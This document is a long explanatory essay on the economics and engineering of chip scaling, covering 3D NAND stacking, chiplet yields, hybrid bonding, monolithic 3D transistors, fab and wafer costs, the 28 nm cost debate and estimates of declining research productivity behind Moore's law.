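Taller stacks need deeper holes, which are harder to etch. A stack of 332 layers is roughly 15 micrometres tall, and its holes are only about a tenth of a micrometre wide. *Investigation of the Connection Schemes between Decks in 3D NAND Flash* describes how such holes tilt and become too narrow at the bottom. Makers therefore build the stack in two or more sections, called decks, and etch each one separately, which repeats some of the expensive steps. Thinner layers would make the holes shallower, but SK hynix engineers quoted in Blocks and Files' *SK hynix breezes past 300-layer 3D NAND mark* warn that thinner plates have more electrical resistance.

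Jones (2020), in *Economics in the 3D Era*, forecast that the cost per bit might stop falling beyond 400 layers. Samsung has only just reached that number, so it is too early to tell whether the forecast was right, but density is already growing more slowly. The density of chips with three bits per cell doubled every 2.5 years from 2015 to 2023, but at the rate since then, doubling would take about four years. Blocks and Files' *Kioxia plots tech route to 1,000 layer 3D NAND by 2027* (2024) reported that Kioxia projected 1,000 layers and 100 Gb per square millimetre by 2027, but the best chips of 2026 have less than half of either.

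### Why logic cannot copy flash memory

Flash memory can use one pattern of holes for every layer because its cells are all alike and connect in long vertical strings. A processor's transistors connect in millions of different arrangements, so each layer needs its own masks, exposures and wiring. EEJournal (2016) also contrasted drilling through all the layers at once with the expense of printing each one.

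The silicon in the holes is also too poor for logic. The plant deposits it as a film, which forms many small crystals instead of one large one. Defects at the boundaries between crystals trap charge and impede the current (Spinelli, Malavena and colleagues, 2021, *Random Telegraph Noise in 3D NAND Flash Memories*). Flash can tolerate this because it does not need to be fast. Samsung's first stacked chip took 49 microseconds to read a page of data, enough time for a 5 GHz processor to run 245,000 clock cycles.

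Heat is the third obstacle. A flash chip reads or writes only a few of its cells at a time, so adding layers barely increases its power use. In a processor, a large share of the transistors switch all the time. A GPU that draws 1,000 watts through two dies of about 800 square millimetres each gives off about 60 watts per square centimetre, and four such layers stacked on the same area would give off about 240 watts per square centimetre.

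The inner layers also get hotter than the outer ones. Suppose that each of n layers gives off power p per unit of area, that all the heat leaves through the top, and that each boundary between layers has thermal resistance r. The uppermost boundary carries the heat of n − 1 layers, the one below it the heat of n − 2, and so on. The bottom layer is therefore hotter than the top one by

r × p × n(n − 1)/2

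The temperature difference is rp for two layers, 6rp for four and 28rp for eight. Better bonding materials reduce r, but the difference still grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

Designers can avoid much of this by stacking hot circuits on cool ones. AMD sells desktop processors with an extra die of SRAM, which uses little power. At first AMD put this die on top of the processor cores. In 2024 it moved the memory underneath, so the cores sit next to the cooler and can run at higher clock rates.

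### Bonding finished chips

Bonding lets a manufacturer combine chips made in different plants by different processes. The pitch of the connections determines how much data can pass between them. The older method joins the chips with tiny balls of solder called microbumps. In hybrid bonding, the plant polishes two surfaces of copper pads and glass-like insulator until they are almost perfectly flat, then presses them together. The insulators stick to each other, and heating makes the copper expand and fuse. Typical pitches are roughly as follows:

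| Method | Pitch | Connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Solder microbumps | 40 µm | 625 |
| Hybrid bonding of single dies | 9 µm | 12,000 |
| Hybrid bonding of whole wafers | 1 µm | 1,000,000 |

Bonding whole wafers allows a finer pitch because the plant aligns them once instead of placing each die. Flash makers already use this method. Kioxia builds the memory cells and the control circuits on separate wafers and then bonds the wafers. StorageReview's *SK hynix at FMS 2026* reports a 375-layer wafer-bonded design from SK hynix.

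High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies on top of a base die that handles communication. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias carry signals through the stack. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, which together carry about 2 terabytes per second when each runs at 8 gigabits per second. So many connections are practical because the stack and the processor sit only a few millimetres apart on a shared layer of fine wiring.

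SK hynix showed HBM4 stacks of 16 dies in August 2026. Each stack holds 16 times as much data as one die in the same area, but the manufacturer has to make all 16 dies in full and then thin and bond them, so the cost per bit rises slightly instead of falling. Failed bonds raise it further. If each of 16 bonds succeeds 99% of the time, only 85% of the stacks work. Manufacturers therefore need a success rate closer to 99.9%, at which 98% of the stacks work. All About Circuits notes that each added die also makes the stack harder to cool.

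AMD's MI355X, an AI processor launched in 2025, combines most of these methods. Hybrid bonding joins its eight compute dies, made on a 3 nm process, to two larger base dies beneath them, made on a 6 nm process. Eight HBM stacks sit beside these dies, each with 12 memory dies and its own base die, which brings the package to 114 dies. AMD counts 185 billion transistors in the processor. Using an older process for the two larger base dies reduces density only slightly, since they contain mostly memory and communication circuits, which have almost stopped shrinking.

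### The yield of small and large dies

Small dies that work together as one processor are called chiplets. Their main economic advantage is yield. If defects land at random with an average density of D per unit of area, the Poisson distribution gives the share of dies of area A that have none:

yield = exp(−A × D)

With D = 0.1 per square centimetre, a plausible value for a mature process, an 800 mm² die has a yield of exp(−0.8), or 45%, and a 200 mm² die has a yield of 82%. Four random 200 mm² dies would all work only 45% of the time, the same as the large die. Chiplets save money only because the manufacturer can test them before assembly and discard the bad ones.

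The table gives the silicon needed for each working processor. The last column includes 10% more area for the circuits that link the dies and assumes that 98% of assemblies succeed. Silicon Semiconductor reports a yield above 98% for TSMC's packages at 5.5 times the reticle limit.

| Dies per processor | Area of each | Yield of each | Silicon per working processor | With links and assembly losses |
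|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 mm² | 45% | 1,780 mm² | – |
| 2 | 400 mm² | 67% | 1,190 mm² | 1,390 mm² |
| 4 | 200 mm² | 82% | 980 mm² | 1,120 mm² |
| 8 | 100 mm² | 90% | 880 mm² | 1,000 mm² |

Four chiplets save 37% of the silicon even after these losses, but the saving shrinks as the defect density D falls. If D falls by half, the large die needs 1,190 mm² per working processor and four chiplets need 1,000 mm², a saving of only 16%. Chiplets are therefore most valuable early in the life of a process, when defects are common.

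GPU designers further reduce the yield advantage of smaller dies by including spare cores and switching off faulty ones, so one defect rarely ruins a large die. Signals also take more time and energy to travel between dies than within one. These two factors may be why large dies are still common. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC expects its shipments of dies larger than 500 mm² to grow sixfold between 2022 and 2026. Designers also use chiplets to get past the reticle limit, and TSMC plans packages with up to 24 HBM stacks for 2029.

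### Growing transistors on top of finished wiring

Monolithic 3D would connect layers much more densely than bonding because chipmakers would build each layer in place, using lithography to align it to the one below within nanometres. The obstacle is that the heat needed to make silicon transistors in an upper layer can damage the wiring beneath. According to *All WSe2 1T1R resistive RAM cell*, modern copper wiring and its insulators cannot withstand more than 400 °C, whereas activating the dopants in silicon usually takes 600 to 1,000 °C. A CFET avoids this problem because chipmakers finish both of its transistors before adding any wiring.

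Researchers have tried materials that tolerate a cooler process, such as metal oxides and carbon nanotubes, but these make worse transistors than crystalline silicon. In May 2026 a team at the University of Illinois led by Qing Cao published a way to use silicon itself, in a *Nature* paper titled "Monolithic three-dimensional integration of silicon transistors". O'Boyle (2026), in *A new way to build chips*, describes the process:

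1. The team dopes the silicon heavily and evenly while it is still on a separate wafer, where heat does no harm.
2. It peels off a sheet of single-crystal silicon no more than 10 nm thick.
3. A roll laminator presses the sheet onto a wafer with finished circuits. The bond needs no more than 200 °C.
4. The team makes transistors in the sheet, connects them to the layer below with vertical metal lines, and repeats the process.

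An ordinary transistor needs different dopants in its source, channel and drain. The Illinois transistors have the same doping throughout, and the gate can cut off the current because the sheet is so thin. A flexible sheet also follows small bumps in the surface below, which helps avoid the gaps that form between two rigid wafers.

*Silicon goes vertical with rollable transistor layers* (van Gerven, 2026) describes three layers of 625 transistors each, of which 98% to 100% worked. The transistors carried about as much current as ordinary silicon ones and at least three to four times as much as monolithic devices made from other materials. The researchers also made logic circuits and an SRAM cell with its six transistors spread over three layers. The circuits took up as little as a third of the area of flat ones.

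The currents are the most important result, since they show that transistors made at low temperatures need not be slow. The 98% yield is impressive for a university laboratory but too low to support O'Boyle's conclusion that it indicates strong potential for industry. At that yield, only 89% of six-transistor memory cells would work, and a chip with a billion transistors would have 20 million faulty ones. Cao's team is preparing to transfer the process to a foundry, which would have to reduce the failure rate by many orders of magnitude.

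### Gains per area, per dollar and per watt

Stacking always fits more transistors into the same footprint, but the gain varies widely. The densest flash chip of 2026 has about 9.4 billion cells per square millimetre, each a transistor, while a large GPU has about 125 million transistors in the same area. Most of that difference comes from the flash chip's 332 layers.

Stacking's effect on cost depends on how much work each new layer takes. *KVNAND*, which proposes running language models directly from flash, uses prices of $0.11 per gigabyte for 128-layer flash and $4.62 per gigabyte for a common type of DRAM. DRAM costs more partly because each cell stores only one bit and needs a capacitor, but also because DRAM makers have no equivalent in production to the flash process of etching every layer at once. Jones wrote in 2020 that there was no clear solution to DRAM's scaling problem.

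Suppose a second layer of logic transistors costs 80% as much as the first, because the two share a wafer and a package. Two layers then provide twice the transistors for 1.8 times the cost, a saving of 10% per transistor. If adding the second layer ruins one chip in ten, the saving disappears.

Stacking saves power only by shortening wires, since the energy a transistor needs to switch stays the same. Folding a circuit into n layers divides its floor area by n, so horizontal distances shrink by a factor of √n. If charging wires accounts for half of a processor's power, two layers reduce the total by about 15% and three by about 21%. But the heat then has to leave through a smaller area. With three layers, the processor gives off 2.4 times as much heat per square millimetre as the flat version, so it needs a correspondingly better cooler or a lower clock rate.

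## What a plant, a wafer and a transistor cost

A leading chip plant cost about $4 million to build in the early 1970s and costs more than $20 billion today. For most of that time, chipmakers could afford the increase because each wafer held so many more transistors that the cost per transistor kept falling. Since about 2014, engineers and analysts have argued over whether it is still falling. They have little hard data because foundries keep their costs and most of their prices secret.

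### Rock's law

Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip plant doubles about every four years. Moore attributed the law to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). The table compares it with reported costs. The early figures and the 2015 figure come from Quartz (2026), and the 2010 figure comes from MIT Technology Review's *The High Cost of Upholding Moore's Law* (2010). Semiconductor Digest got the 2025 figure from Exyte, which builds chip plants. The last row is an estimate from Bajarin's *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026).

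| Year | Reported cost of a leading plant | Rock's law, starting from $4 million in 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| early 1970s | $4 million | $4 million |
| 2010 | $3–5 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 2015 | $14 billion | $8 billion |
| 2025 | over $20 billion | $46 billion |
| 2026 | $28–30 billion | $55 billion |

Plant costs rose as fast as Rock's law predicts until at least 2015 and have since risen more slowly. Inflation accounts for three of the roughly 13 doublings since 1971, as US consumer prices are now about eight times as high.

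A bigger problem with these figures is that plants differ in size, so one that costs twice as much may make twice as many wafers. The cost per thousand wafers of monthly capacity is a fairer measure, and two analysts' estimates allow that comparison. Bajarin puts the cost of a plant for TSMC's N5 process at $16 billion for 50,000 wafers a month. For plants of about the same capacity, the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated $20 billion at 3 nm and $28 billion at 2 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. The last column spreads the cost over five years of full production, or 3 million wafers.

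| Process | Plant for 50,000 wafers a month | Per 1,000 wafers a month | Plant cost per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | $16 billion | $320 million | $5,300 |
| 3 nm | $20 billion | $400 million | $6,700 |
| 2 nm | $28 billion | $560 million | $9,300 |

N5 entered production in 2020 and N2 in late 2025, so the cost of a given capacity has been doubling every six or seven years. IBS made its 2 nm estimate before any such plant was running, but Bajarin's estimate of $28–30 billion for N2 and A16 is close to it. TSMC does not publish a figure, but its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that N2 capacity costs "substantially" more than the same capacity for N3, and that A14 will cost still more.

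From N5 to N2, transistor density rose by a factor of 1.9 for logic and 1.5 for a typical mix of logic, memory and analog circuits, according to TSMC's figures. The cost of capacity rose by a factor of about 1.8. A dollar spent on a plant therefore buys slightly more logic transistors per month than in 2020, but about a fifth fewer transistors in the typical mix.

These figures assume that the plant is busy. In 2010 Brian Krzanich, then Intel's head of manufacturing, called a half-empty fab "the most expensive thing on the planet". At half capacity, the plant cost of a 2 nm wafer rises from $9,300 to $18,700.

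### Tools, cleanroom and building

Most of the money spent on a chip plant goes into machines. Exyte estimates that $4–6 billion of a plant's total cost of $20 billion or more goes to the facility, including a cleanroom of about 40,000 square metres, and the rest to roughly 2,000 machines. Construction accounts for a larger share of the cost of Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, at $6 billion of at least $17 billion.

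Quartz reports that services such as air handling, exhaust and ultrapure water make up almost two-thirds of the cost of the facility. It puts etching and deposition at 40–50% of equipment spending. SemiAnalysis' *Can You Trust Semiconductor Capital* puts lithography at about 22%, based on the revenues of the largest toolmakers, and accuses ASML of consistently overstating it. Together these shares give a rough breakdown of a $20 billion plant:

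| Part of the plant | Cost |
|---|---|
| Air, exhaust, water and other services | $3.3 billion |
| Structure and the rest of the building | $1.7 billion |
| Lithography machines | $3.3 billion |
| Etching and deposition machines | $6.8 billion |
| Other machines, such as those for cleaning and inspection | $4.9 billion |

The average tool costs about $7.5 million and an EUV machine costs about $200 million, but ASML's machines account for only about a sixth of the plant's cost.

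Chipmakers used to save money by reusing tools from one generation to the next. Bajarin estimates that they reused 60–70% of their equipment at the last major transition, but that the share is collapsing because nanosheets and backside power have made many older tools obsolete. Exyte says construction costs twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan and takes 38 months instead of about 20, though the tools cost about the same. Doubling the cost of a $5 billion building raises the cost of a $20 billion plant by a quarter.

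Announced totals are a poor guide to the cost of a plant. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Fab Costs* points out that TSMC's original figure for Arizona covered all spending from 2021 to 2029, while its figure for plants in Taiwan covered only the initial construction and equipment. TSMC's later $165 billion commitment in Arizona pays for six plants, two packaging facilities and a research centre, so each plant costs at most $27.5 billion on average, half of what Rock's law predicts. Quartz is therefore wrong to say that the commitment matches the law.

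### TSMC's spending and demand

TSMC spent $29.8 billion on plants and equipment in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the company planned in January 2026 to spend $52–56 billion that year and raised the plan to $60–64 billion in July. Spending will have doubled in two years, but the technology has not become twice as expensive. TSMC attributed the increase to demand for AI chips.

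If TSMC had spent all the money on 3 nm capacity in 2024 and on 2 nm capacity in 2026, the higher cost of 2 nm capacity would explain roughly a 1.4-fold rise in spending, based on IBS's estimates. Extra capacity would explain the remaining factor of about 1.5. Part of the money goes to packaging and older processes, so the higher cost of new capacity probably explains even less of the rise.

TSMC's revenue has grown almost as fast as its spending. Revenue was about $90 billion in 2024 and $122 billion in 2025, and Chan (2026), in *Taiwan's chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion*, reports that TSMC expects it to grow by slightly more than 40% in 2026. Capital spending was therefore 33% of revenue in 2024 and 34% in 2025, and would be about 36% in 2026 at that growth rate. According to Conversable Economist, the usual range for TSMC is 30–50%.

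In 2009 the research firm iSuppli predicted that below about 18 nm, manufacturing tools would become too expensive for volume production to pay for (Evertiq, *Is Moore's Law becoming academic?*, 2009). The tools did become very expensive, but the market grew enough to cover their cost.

### From a dozen firms to three

About a dozen firms made leading-edge chips in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026, according to the consultancy Simon-Kucher. The three that make leading-edge logic are TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

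Plants have become too large for most companies to fill. Tom's Hardware estimates that a wafer holds 586 phone processors of 105 square millimetres each, of which about 500 work if the yield is 85%. A plant that makes 50,000 wafers a month would produce 300 million working processors a year. That is about as many as Intel sold in 2014, which the economist Kenneth Flamm puts at 300 to 400 million. A foundry can fill such a plant by combining orders from many customers, whose busy periods differ.

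*Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018) reports that Intel told its investors in 2012 that only three companies, Samsung, TSMC and Intel itself, would have enough volume to justify leading-edge logic plants by 2016. Intel overlooked GlobalFoundries, which grew by taking over IBM's chip business. But GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018, so the prediction came true only two years late.

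The number of companies making leading-edge chips could change again. Intel plans to spend $20 billion on plants and equipment in 2026, a third of TSMC's budget, and SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* argues that rising costs could force either Intel or Samsung out. Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese company, aims to start 2 nm production in 2027. *Fab Tracker February 2026* (2026) puts Rapidus's 2026 spending at about $8 billion. It also notes that SMIC is supplying Chinese customers with 7 and 5 nm chips despite US restrictions.

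### Wafers, masks and designs

Wafers have become much more expensive. A processed wafer cost less than $5,000 about ten years ago, according to HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*. Estimates for a 3 nm wafer are around $20,000. IBS predicted $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, and another forecast put it at $25,000. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites a report of a much smaller increase, which would put the price at $22,000 to $24,000.

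These are prices, and TSMC's costs are much lower. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 59.9% in 2025. At that margin, a wafer that sells for $20,000 would cost about $8,000 to make.

A customer also has to buy a set of masks, which costs the same however many wafers the customer orders. Flamm cites estimates of $450,000 to $700,000 for a set at 130 nm in 2001 and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm. The 14 nm masks add $2,000 to $3,600 to the cost of each wafer in an order of 5,000, but less than $200 in an order of 100,000.

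Before that, engineers have to design the chip, which includes specifying it, laying it out, simulating it, testing prototypes and often writing software for it. Two widely quoted sets of estimates of the design cost differ. Flamm reports one from the research firm Gartner, and Live in the Future lists the other, from IBS.

| Process | Gartner | IBS |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | under $30 million | – |
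| 28 nm (Gartner: 32/28 nm) | $170 million | $51 million |
| 16/14 nm | $270 million | – |
| 7 nm | – | $298 million |
| 5 nm | – | $542 million |

The estimates for 28 nm differ by a factor of more than three, so they probably cover different chips or different work. Both series rise steeply, but partly because designers are putting more on each chip, so they do not show that designing the same circuit has become ten times as expensive. The design cost per chip again depends heavily on volume. A $542 million design adds $542 to each chip if the company sells a million, and about $5 if it sells 100 million.

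This has kept older plants in use longer. Flamm found that companies were adding capacity for 200 mm wafers, a size the leading plants had moved on from around 2002, because masks and designs for older processes are cheap enough for products that sell in small numbers.

### From the cost of a wafer to the cost of a transistor

The cost of a transistor follows from a simple formula:

cost per transistor = wafer cost / (working chips × transistors per chip)

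Tom's Hardware's phone processor is based on Apple's A17 Pro, which has 19 billion transistors, according to Apple. At $20,000 for a wafer with 498 working chips, each chip costs $40, or $2.11 per billion transistors. If the next process raised the wafer price by 50% and density by 20%, with the chip's area and yield unchanged, the chip would cost $60 and have 22.8 billion transistors. A billion transistors would then cost $2.64, which is 25% more (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25).

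At constant yield, transistors become cheaper only if density rises by a larger factor than wafer cost. For decades, this condition was easily met. *Want 10nm Wafers?* (McLellan, 2013) describes the historical norm as half the area per transistor and a 15% increase in wafer cost each generation. It puts the saving per transistor at 35%, but these figures give 42.5% (1 − 0.5 × 1.15).

Processing got more expensive with each generation, but every so often the industry moved to a larger wafer, which lowered the cost per square millimetre. Flamm calculates that, with a new process every two to three years, transistors became 20% to 30% cheaper each year. The industry last moved to a larger wafer, 300 mm, around 2002. Chipmakers expected to adopt 450 mm wafers at the 22 nm generation but never did. By Intel's figures, the cost of processing a given area of wafer rose 2.5-fold between its 130 nm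 and 14 nm processes.

### Did the cost stop falling at 28 nm?

In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip-stacking company MonolithIC 3D, said that 28 nm was "actually the last node of Moore's Law". Or-Bach argued in Design & Reuse's *We can still make transistors smaller but not cheaper* (2014) that chipmakers could keep shrinking transistors, but the same chip would usually cost more on a newer process.

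Several chipmakers and buyers acted as if this were true. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm generation and kept making graphics chips at 28 nm for five years. Flamm quotes Samsung's director of foundry marketing as saying in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would keep rising. Or-Bach reports that Milind Shah of Google told a conference in December 2023 that the old cost reduction had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Shah's chart, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, shows the cost of 100 million gates flat or rising since 2012.

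Intel disagreed. In *Moore's Law* (Holt, 2016), William Holt, then Intel's head of manufacturing, accepted that the cost per area was rising faster than before but said that transistor density was rising faster still. According to Intel's table from 2015, moving from 22 to 14 nm raised the cost per area by 29% but cut the area per transistor by more than half, so each transistor became almost 40% cheaper.

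Flamm found that Intel's 2015 chart gives different past costs from a similar chart the company showed investors in 2012. With the cost at 90 nm set to 100, the cost at 22 nm is 11 in the 2012 chart and 26 in the 2015 chart. The decline slows over time in the 2012 chart but accelerates in the 2015 one. Flamm thinks Intel stopped measuring density on real chips and switched to a theoretical value that leaves out the space needed for wiring. The 2015 chart also projected a further 41% drop at 10 nm, a process that then arrived years late. Intel's claim that the decline accelerated is therefore poorly supported, though both charts show the cost falling at every step.

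The evidence that costs rose after 28 nm has a weakness too. *Moore's Law at 50* (McLellan, 2016) reports a talk in which Greg Yeric of ARM, a processor-core designer, said that all the charts showing this rise came from a single IBS report based on a model. *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* (Sekar, 2016), a post on MonolithIC 3D's blog, says that new data confirmed Or-Bach's claim, but that data was another IBS table.

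IBS's result depends on what it assumes about yield. Its head, Handel Jones, explained that density grows faster than the cost of a wafer, so the cost per gate would fall if yield stayed constant (quoted by witeken in *Handel Jones*). But Jones expects yield to fall as features shrink. If a new process doubles density and makes a wafer 40% more expensive, a transistor becomes 30% cheaper at constant yield. Yield would have to drop by 30%, for example from 80% to 56%, to cancel that saving. This can happen in the first months of a new process, but yields usually improve a lot afterwards. Yeric said that people had repeatedly predicted the end of Moore's law because they relied too much on early data.

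IBS's more recent estimates may also have been too pessimistic. It estimated that an Apple chip would cost $50 at 3 nm and $85 at 2 nm. With the wafer prices and chip size above, those figures imply yields of 68% and 60%, which are low for such a small chip.

Shah's chart is harder to dismiss, since Google buys advanced chips and should know what they cost. But a buyer's cost includes the foundry's profit, whereas Intel counted only its own manufacturing costs. If a foundry raises its gross margin from 50% to 60% while its production costs stay the same, its customers pay 25% more.

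Production volume explains more of the disagreement. According to Yeric, the cost per transistor keeps falling for a product that sells 100 million units, but falls much less for one that sells 300,000. Intel spread the cost of its masks and designs over hundreds of millions of processors, and few of the companies that complained about rising costs could do the same. Flamm considers this a plausible reason Intel's experience differed from that of foundry customers.

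TSMC's density figures allow a rough check of the claim that transistor costs stopped falling at 28 nm. Its N3E process packs logic 8.6 times as densely as its 16 nm process. If a wafer cost $5,000 in the mid-2010s and costs $20,000 at 3 nm, and yields are similar, the cost of a logic transistor has fallen by about half in eight years. At the old rate of 20% to 30% a year, it would have fallen by 83% to 94%. Memory and analog circuits have shrunk much less, so their transistors have probably not become cheaper. The claim is therefore roughly right for whole chips and for products that sell in small numbers, but too strong for logic made in large volumes.

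### Evidence from chip prices

Economists have tried to get around the secrecy by studying chip prices. Flamm found that price declines slowed for three kinds of product. The export price of Korean DRAM fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose slightly over the next five years. The quality-adjusted price of foundry wafers fell by 16% in 2005 but only 8% in 2010. The US government's price index for microprocessors fell by almost half each year in the early 2000s, but by only 3% a year from late 2011 to early 2015.

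David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that the government's microprocessor price index was misleading. The index compares the list price of the same chip at different times. This works if a maker cuts the price of its old chips whenever it introduces a better one, because the price cut then reflects the improvement. But they found that Intel stopped doing this after 2006, once it had pulled ahead of AMD. They suspected that Intel gave large customers private discounts on old chips instead.

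Their solution was a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on a chip's characteristics and then tracks the price of a fixed level of quality. They also calculated a version using only the prices of newly introduced chips. Bloomberg View's *Breaking Moore's Law?* (2015) gives the results, and the table compares them with Flamm's own hedonic index.

| Index for Intel processors | Period | Yearly fall in price |
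|---|---|---|
| Official | 2008–2013 | 8% |
| Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, hedonic | 2008–2013 | 22% |
| Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, new chips only | 2008–2013 | 43% |
| Flamm, hedonic | 2010–2014 | 3% |

Much of the gap comes from how each side measures quality. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel used scores on a standard performance test, while Flamm used a longer list of features such as clock rate and memory size. Flamm also tested whether Intel had begun to give large hidden discounts on old chips after 2006, some of which should have reached retailers. Flamm found no change in the relation between retail and list prices, or in how that relation varied with a chip's age, in 1,580 monthly prices for 163 processors sold online between 2000 and 2010.

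That test is evidence against the hidden discounts but does not rule them out, since large computer makers negotiate unpublished prices. Flamm's account has the advantage of fitting the other products. But a price can also stop falling because the seller is making more profit. Intel set out to raise its margins from 2010, and three companies controlled most DRAM sales by 2011.

This evidence does little to settle the dispute over 28 nm. Most of the slowdown in Flamm's processor index had happened by 2010, before anyone sold a 28 nm graphics chip, so a stall in transistor costs after 28 nm cannot have caused it. Byrne and colleagues' index for new chips fell faster than manufacturing costs ever did, so it also reflects better designs.

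### The newest estimates

From 3 nm to 2 nm, the change in cost per transistor depends almost entirely on the wafer price. The table applies the formula to the reported prices, using TSMC's density gains, by factors of 1.15 for a whole chip and 1.2 for logic, and assumes constant yield.

| Price of a 2 nm wafer | Increase over 3 nm | Cost per transistor, whole chip | Cost per transistor, logic |
|---|---|---|---|
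| $22,000 | 10% | −4% | −8% |
| $24,000 | 20% | +4% | 0% |
| $25,000 | 25% | +9% | +4% |
| $30,000 | 50% | +30% | +25% |

The smaller price increases seem more likely. IBS's estimates imply that a 2 nm plant adds about $2,700 to the cost of a wafer, close to the $2,000 to $4,000 in the first two rows. A price increase of $10,000 would have given TSMC a much higher profit on each wafer, unless yields were very poor. But TSMC said in January that N2 would lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points in 2026. This is weak evidence, because new processes usually start out less profitable. Transistors at 2 nm probably cost about the same as at 3 nm, or slightly more.

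In Bajarin's model, the cost rises much more sharply for large AI chips, from about $5.40 per billion transistors at N5 to about $11 at A16. These costs are higher than the phone processor's partly because large dies have lower yields. By TSMC's figures, A16 is roughly 1.6 times as dense as N5, so each working die would have to cost 3.3 times as much for the cost per transistor to double. More expensive plants account for a factor of only about 1.8. The rest has to come from lower yields, higher margins or other production costs, all of which are hard to estimate from outside. Bajarin is more confident about the direction of the trend than about the exact numbers.

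Even if Bajarin is right, buyers of AI chips have good reason to pay for a newer process. A processor with 208 billion transistors, as many as Nvidia's B100, would cost about $1,200 more to make at A16 than at N5. But three generations of power savings would, by TSMC's figures, let it do the same work with about 380 watts instead of 1,000. That would save almost $2,200 in electricity over five years of constant use at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A phone processor uses a few watts and is idle for most of the day, so its buyer gets longer battery life but saves almost nothing on electricity.

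## How much more research each doubling takes

The chip industry has had to pay for more researchers as well as more expensive plants. The best-known estimate, from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), is that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. The paper also looks for the same pattern in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole. Its estimate for chips depends heavily on which research is counted, and the industry-wide versions range from 8 to 26 times. All of them mean that each doubling took roughly 10% to 16% more research than the one before.

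### Research budgets divided by wages

The method rests on a simple equation:

growth rate of the technology = research productivity × research effort

The economists calculate research productivity by dividing growth by research effort. Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity stays constant, so a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year. The economists designed the study to test that assumption.

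The economists assume in their 2017 working paper that the number of transistors on a chip has doubled every two years since 1971. That is a growth rate of 35% a year with continuous compounding, which they use, or 41% as an ordinary yearly increase. They often call the quantity that doubles "density", but their data are transistors per chip.

The measure of research effort is the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 toolmakers worldwide, including Intel, Fairchild, Texas Instruments, Motorola and Samsung, divided by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of such people the money could have hired. At the wages in the data, a research budget of $1 billion equals about 20,600 researchers in 1995 and 10,800 in 2015. This is only an effective number, since part of any budget pays for machines and materials. Adjusting the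 spending for consumer prices instead would make a laboratory with a constant staff appear to grow, because salaries rise faster than prices.

Effort measured this way rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. Growth is assumed to have stayed at 35% a year, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

Inverting research productivity gives the number of researcher-years that a doubling takes. If the industry had employed 1,000 effective researchers in 1971, a doubling would have taken 2,000 researcher-years then and 36,000 in 2014, an 18-fold increase. There were 21.5 doublings in those 43 years, so each took about 14% more research than the previous one. At that rate, more than half of the research effort between 1971 and 2014 took place in the last ten years.

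### Which research to count

Many of the firms that developed early chips also made other products, and their accounts rarely show how much of their research concerned semiconductors, so the economists estimate the share from patents. Patent offices put semiconductor devices in class H01L. If 10% of a company's recent patents are in that class, the economists count 10% of its research spending as semiconductor research.

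The "broad" measure of research effort counts all the research spending of specialised firms such as Intel, but scales down that of conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba by the share of their patents that are for semiconductors. The "narrow" measure scales down every firm's spending in this way. Some variants also halve the spending of conglomerates, and of newer companies that focus on memory chips or on chips for televisions and cars, because even their semiconductor patents may have little to do with Moore's law.

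The first two columns of figures come from the 2017 paper, and the last two follow from the rise in effort.

| What counts | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in research productivity | Extra research per doubling | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8× | 4.8% | 10% | 0.14 |
| Narrow, conglomerates halved | 11× | 5.6% | 12% | 0.16 |
| Baseline | 18× | 6.8% | 14% | 0.19 |
| Broad, conglomerates halved | 26× | 7.6% | 16% | 0.22 |
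| Intel only, narrow | 347× | 13.6% | 31% | 0.39 |

β measures how steep the diminishing returns are, as explained below. The baseline appears to be the broad measure without halving. Halving raises the result because conglomerates did much of the early research, so it shrinks the 1971 total more than the 2014 one.

The Intel figure is a poor guide to the industry. Intel was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4% of the industry's research. Most of the 347-fold rise came from Intel's growth from a start-up into one of the largest firms in its field, and would have happened even if the work had not become harder.

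By 2010, the narrow measure leaves out more than nine-tenths of Intel's research, because the share of Intel's patents in H01L had fallen to 8%, from 75% in 1970. Intel was still developing its own manufacturing processes, which surely took more than 8% of its research budget. The broad measure has the opposite weakness, because it includes everything Intel spent on designing processors. If the patent shares were the only source of error, the true figure would probably lie between 8 and 18.

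### How the estimate fell from 75 to 18

The headline figure changed a lot before publication. A draft dated 4 January 2017 put the rise at more than 75-fold in its abstract and 78-fold in its text, with variants from 25 to 1,382. On the same day, the economist Brad DeLong posted *Must-Read* (2017), which quotes an abstract with the figure 25. The dates do not show which draft was earlier. Since 25 is also the lowest variant in the other draft, the two may differ mainly in which measure the economists put first. The figure was 18 by September 2017 and remained 18 in the published article.

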